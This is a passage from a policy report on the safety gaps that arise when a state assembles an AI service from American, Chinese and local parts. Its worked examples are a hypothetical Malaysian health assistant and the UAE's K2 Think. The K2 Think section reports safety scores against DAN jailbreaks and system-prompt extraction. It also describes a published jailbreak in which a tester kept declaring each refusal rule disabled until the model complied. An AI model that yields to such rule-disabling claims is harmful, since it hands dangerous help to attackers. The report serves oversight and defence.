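Alibaba may respond by publishing an improved model, but it doesn't know that the ministry has a copy of the old one. The local firm may have finished its contract. Neither the data centre nor Anthropic has any reason to follow news about Qwen. The warning is public, but nobody is responsible for reading it and acting on it for this system.

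If someone at the ministry does see it, the next step is to try the text on the adapted copy, since further training and compression may have changed how the model reacts. A competent engineer could do this in an hour or so. Fixing the problem takes much longer, because the ministry can't just install a new Alibaba release over its existing model. The firm that did the Malay training would have to repeat it on the new version, compress that version and test the result. As the DeepSeek case shows, the new version may have the same weakness.

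A filter around the model is a quicker defence. The ministry could block the published text the same day, although attackers would soon try variations. For the part of the assistant that runs on Claude, Anthropic can change its filters for all customers at once, as it did after the flaw in Fable. The ministry would get that fix without doing anything, but it couldn't check beforehand whether the new filter blocks Malay questions about medicines.

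Officials also have trouble knowing whom to warn. The British and American testers of Kimi K3 published their findings before Moonshot released the weights, but they had no list of operators to notify.

### When two sets of rules conflict

No American rule appears to forbid the ministry's design, provided that the chips have a licence. The difficulties come when the ministry needs help.

The American export programme bans Chinese open-weight models, including Qwen. For other foreign open-weight models, the International Trade Administration allows an American company to qualify a model by taking on its deployment, integration, fine-tuning, security and support. That would suit a ministry with few engineers well, because it could take any problem with the model to one company. American companies may still support Qwen outside the programme, but a ministry that bought its hardware through an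 approved package would need a separate arrangement for Qwen, and would have to manage another division of responsibility between suppliers.

Each consortium in the programme has a lead company, the "anchor member", which must be American, but the notice makes this company the single point of contact for the programme, not for the foreign buyer.

Excluding Chinese models may also make them harder to supervise. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions without a governed alternative push people towards less visible channels. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. Comparing a ministry to these employees is imperfect, because a ministry chooses its own model. But a ministry that wanted to keep Qwen might well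 not tell its American suppliers about it, and they would then know even less about the system they were supporting.

Alibaba's engineers know Qwen best, so the ministry might want to give them remote access to its machines while they trace the flaw. The November chip rule probably wouldn't require a licence for this. If the ministry's eight chips are H100s, they amount to about one percent of the computing power that a data centre may supply to Chinese companies without a licence, and the work would be for the ministry rather than for Alibaba.

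The data centre might refuse anyway. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to the total across all tenants, so another tenant could already have brought the data centre close to the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also expects data centres to check their customers' direct and indirect owners. A manager who risks losing access to chips has little reason to let Alibaba's staff log in, even if a lawyer thinks it is allowed.

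BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. At almost no cost, Malaysia or a data centre there could ask BIS to confirm that a developer may help a local customer fix a safety flaw without a licence.

Private rules conflict too. The ministry would need Anthropic's permission to test the complete assistant with hostile questions, because the router would send some of them to Claude.

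### K2 Think

The UAE's K2 Think combined Chinese, local and American parts. According to *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and trained it to reason. The university ran the resulting model on the Wafer-Scale Engine, a very large processor from the American company Cerebras, where it generates about 2,000 tokens per second.

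Like the hypothetical assistant, K2 Think uses more than one model. An external language model first reads the user's question and writes a plan. K2 Think then produces three answers, and an external model compares them in pairs and keeps the best. Cheng and colleagues describe the planning model only as an instruction-tuned language model, so readers can't tell from that description whose safety training it brings to the system.

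Alibaba's safety work probably contributed little. The university started from a base version of Qwen, and developers normally teach a model to refuse harmful requests after the base version is built. The university first trained the model on worked examples, including some general conversation, and then on nearly 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. None of those subjects is about refusing harmful requests.

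The university did test for safety and published the results with the model. It used 100 cases from each of several public benchmarks, and the model scored 0.75 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest.

| Test | Safe score |
|---|---|
| HarmfulQ, plain harmful questions | 0.99 |
| DialogueSafety, attempts spread over a conversation | 0.99 |
| Multilingual attacks | 0.83 |
| HarmBench, a broader set of harmful requests | 0.56 |
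| Physical safety | 0.49 |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 0.47 |
| "Do Anything Now", a well-known role-play jailbreak | 0.43 |
| Attempts to extract the system's hidden instructions | 0.35 |

With 100 cases per test, a score such as 0.47 has a margin of error of about ten points either way. That is precise enough to show that K2 Think was much worse at refusing to help with cyberattacks than at refusing plain harmful questions. Cheng and colleagues themselves point out the weak results, but they don't make clear whether the external models were running during the safety tests.

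The hidden instructions mattered soon after release, when Adversa AI used the displayed reasoning to get past the safeguards. SecurityWeek's *UAE’s K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features* gives the example of a tester asking how to hotwire a car. After each refusal, the tester repeated the request and added a line saying that the rule behind the refusal was disabled, until no rules were left.

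The university itself had already given K2 Think a poor score, 0.35, for keeping its instructions secret. The problem lay in the assembled system, so neither Alibaba's tests of Qwen nor Cerebras's tests of its processor could have revealed it.

In January 2026 the university replaced the Chinese base model with its own. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that the university calls "fully sovereign" because it controlled the data and training from beginning to end. Before release, testers also tried to provoke failures specific to the region and its culture. The model refused 89.5 percent of requests to write code that exploits security flaws, which the university reports as an improvement of more than 66 percent over earlier releases. It scored at least 97 percent in three of four broad areas of safety, but 83 percent in the fourth, privacy and physical safety,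 where the university rated the risk as critical.

Owning the base model closes some gaps. The university knows what went into the model and can retrain it when someone finds a flaw, without waiting for Alibaba. It still has a foreign hardware partner, since a press release from MBZUAI (2026) lists Cerebras among the organisations behind the launch. Owning the model also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In an outside evaluation by Artificial Analysis, V2's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, was 52 percent, much lower than the 89 percent of the model it was built on. A health ministry would still need to be careful.

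Few states can afford to train a base model of this size. If the Malaysian ministry downloaded V2 instead, it would be in much the same position as with Qwen, although it could at least inspect the training data and code.

### What several suppliers are good for

The gaps in a mixed stack do not by themselves justify buying everything from one company. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes three risks for a state that depends on imported AI: the supplier raises its prices or offers a worse product, limits supply when computing power is short, or cuts off access altogether. Having alternatives helps with all three, though it can't eliminate the risk of a cutoff. Egypt's experience shows that rival bids can bring a buyer better attention from both sides.

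Continuity matters for safety as well as sovereignty. If the assistant had used Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its hard questions would have gone unanswered for 18 days, while the adapted Qwen copy kept working. The ministry would have needed a plan for those questions. If the router had sent them to Qwen, patients would have received answers from a model that the designers had considered too weak for the job. Sending them to a nurse would have been slower but safer, and either fallback would have needed its own testing.

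The backup also doesn't have to be Chinese. A ministry can keep running any weights it has downloaded, including American ones such as Google's Gemma. During the June order, a second American supplier would also have kept the assistant running, because the order covered only Anthropic's two newest models. Leicht, who thinks most middle powers should prefer American AI, doubts that Chinese developers will keep releasing strong open models once other countries depend on them. Woodward and Rogoyski are more favourable to open weights as a hedge, but consider them more politically exposed than people commonly assume. Chinese weights add the most protection if Washington restricts American models in general, or if they are better than the American ones a ministry can download.

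A second supplier can also help catch mistakes. The ministry could send a sample of questions to both models and have a clinician review any disagreements, which it couldn't do with only one model. K2 Think's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 86.3 to 90.8 percent when an external model chose the best of three answers, which is some indirect evidence that a second model is useful. Medical questions are different, though, and two models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

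### Which gaps come from mixing

The table compares the Malaysian assistant with two simpler designs. In one, several American suppliers provide the parts, and in the other, a single foreign company hosts and runs everything.

| Gap in the mixed stack | Several American suppliers | One foreign supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the combination | Remains | The supplier can test it, but may have no duty to |
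| Each supplier's duty ends at its own layer | Remains | Mostly closes |
| A fix or warning has no recipient | Remains if the ministry downloads a model | Mostly closes, since the supplier can apply the fix |
| Logs are split | Remains | Closes, but the supplier holds the logs |
| Two sets of rules conflict | Conflicts over Chinese parts disappear; some contract terms may still clash | Mostly closes |
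| Nobody has to test in Malay | Remains | Remains |
| Incident reports go to the supplier's home authorities | Remains | Remains |

The last two gaps come from importing AI at all. Most of the others come from using several suppliers, whatever their nationality, or from downloading a model instead of renting it. Only the conflict between American rules and Chinese parts depends on the suppliers' home states being rivals.

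But rivalry can make the other gaps worse. Suppliers from rival states are less likely to compare logs or discuss a fault, and Anthropic's ownership rule keeps Chinese-owned firms from working on the Claude part of the assistant.

A single supplier can change the model without asking or withdraw the whole service. It also investigates its own failures, and OpenAI's slow notice to Australia shows what can happen when the company that caused an incident holds the only good record of it. One supplier may still be the safer choice for a ministry with very few technical staff. Chatham House considers hedging best suited to countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have the expertise to manage hybrid systems, but many states that hedge lack that expertise.

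### Filling the empty cells

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk lies in how organisations deploy and contain capable models, and that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure. This is encouraging for importing states, because the rows of the grid they can most easily change are those for the local firm, the router and the whole assistant.

Testing the assembled system before launch would fill the evaluation cells in all three of those rows. Testers would run questions in Malay through the complete chain, using the same compressed file and filters that patients will get, and clinicians would check the answers.

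Ruling out even a low rate of dangerous answers takes many test questions. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer with probability *p*, the chance that *n* questions reveal no problem is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If we set that chance at 5 percent, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after 100 questions without a dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or 300 dangerous answers a day if the assistant answers 10,000 questions daily. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1 percent, or ten a day, would take about 3,000 questions without a dangerous answer. At two minutes per answer, a clinician would need 100 hours to check them all. A ministry can afford this, but it has to repeat at least part of the work whenever the firm updates the model or Anthropic replaces the version of Claude.

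Singapore's 2025 pilot, which paired organisations with specialist testers, is the closest example of this remedy in use. K2 Think V2 is another example, although its developer did the testing itself.

**Notice clauses** would fill the incident cells for companies under contract with the ministry. The local firm could promise to report any dangerous answer it finds, and the data centre could do the same for intrusions. Anthropic might agree to warn the ministry about faults in Claude, but a single ministry would have limited power to insist. Leicht notes that buyers usually can't enforce precise conditions of access under developers' standard terms, and proposes agreements between governments and developers that would set the terms for individual contracts. Leicht is mainly concerned with secure access, but such an agreement could also require prompt notice of incidents. Existing deals of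 this kind are mostly narrow. The one Leicht considers closest to the idea, between Britain and the United States, had stalled.

No contract clause can bind Alibaba, because downloading a model creates no continuing relationship. The ministry can instead pay the local firm to follow news about Qwen, test each reported flaw on the adapted copy and report back within a few days. This would probably take a small part of one engineer's time, plus a budget for retraining the model when necessary. There is no public example of such an arrangement in a hedging state's AI contract, though most of these contracts are unpublished.

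**A named responsible operator** would be the one organisation that answers for the router, the matching of logs and the behaviour of the assistant as a whole, whichever component failed. Vietnam's AI law comes close to this by placing duties on the provider that puts a system into use. According to Gomes, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes those who deploy modified models liable for those models, which gives deployers a financial reason to test their changes.

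A small Malaysian firm, however, would want insurance or a higher fee before accepting responsibility for Claude's mistakes as well as its own, and one serious case might bankrupt it. If the ministry takes on that responsibility itself, it can afford to compensate patients, but it would also be regulating its own service. It would be better for a separate body, such as an auditor or a medical regulator, to receive the incident reports.

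Regional pooling is the most promising way to cover the base model. If several ministries run Qwen3-32B, they could share one laboratory instead of each having a team study it. The laboratory could test the original model, try new jailbreaks on each country's adapted version and warn affected operators. Chatham House recommends that partner states harmonise their procurement standards, which would also let them demand the same tests and notice clauses from suppliers. It expects small groups to coordinate more easily than large ones if their members trust one another.

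The main difficulty would be trust, because each government would have to tell the laboratory which model and version it runs in order to receive warnings. Hedging states rarely publish that information, and an attacker would find it useful. Southeast Asia already shares some of the necessary tools, including Singapore's guard models and the Malay prompts from the international testing exercise. It does not yet appear to have a list of who runs which model, or anyone responsible for contacting them.
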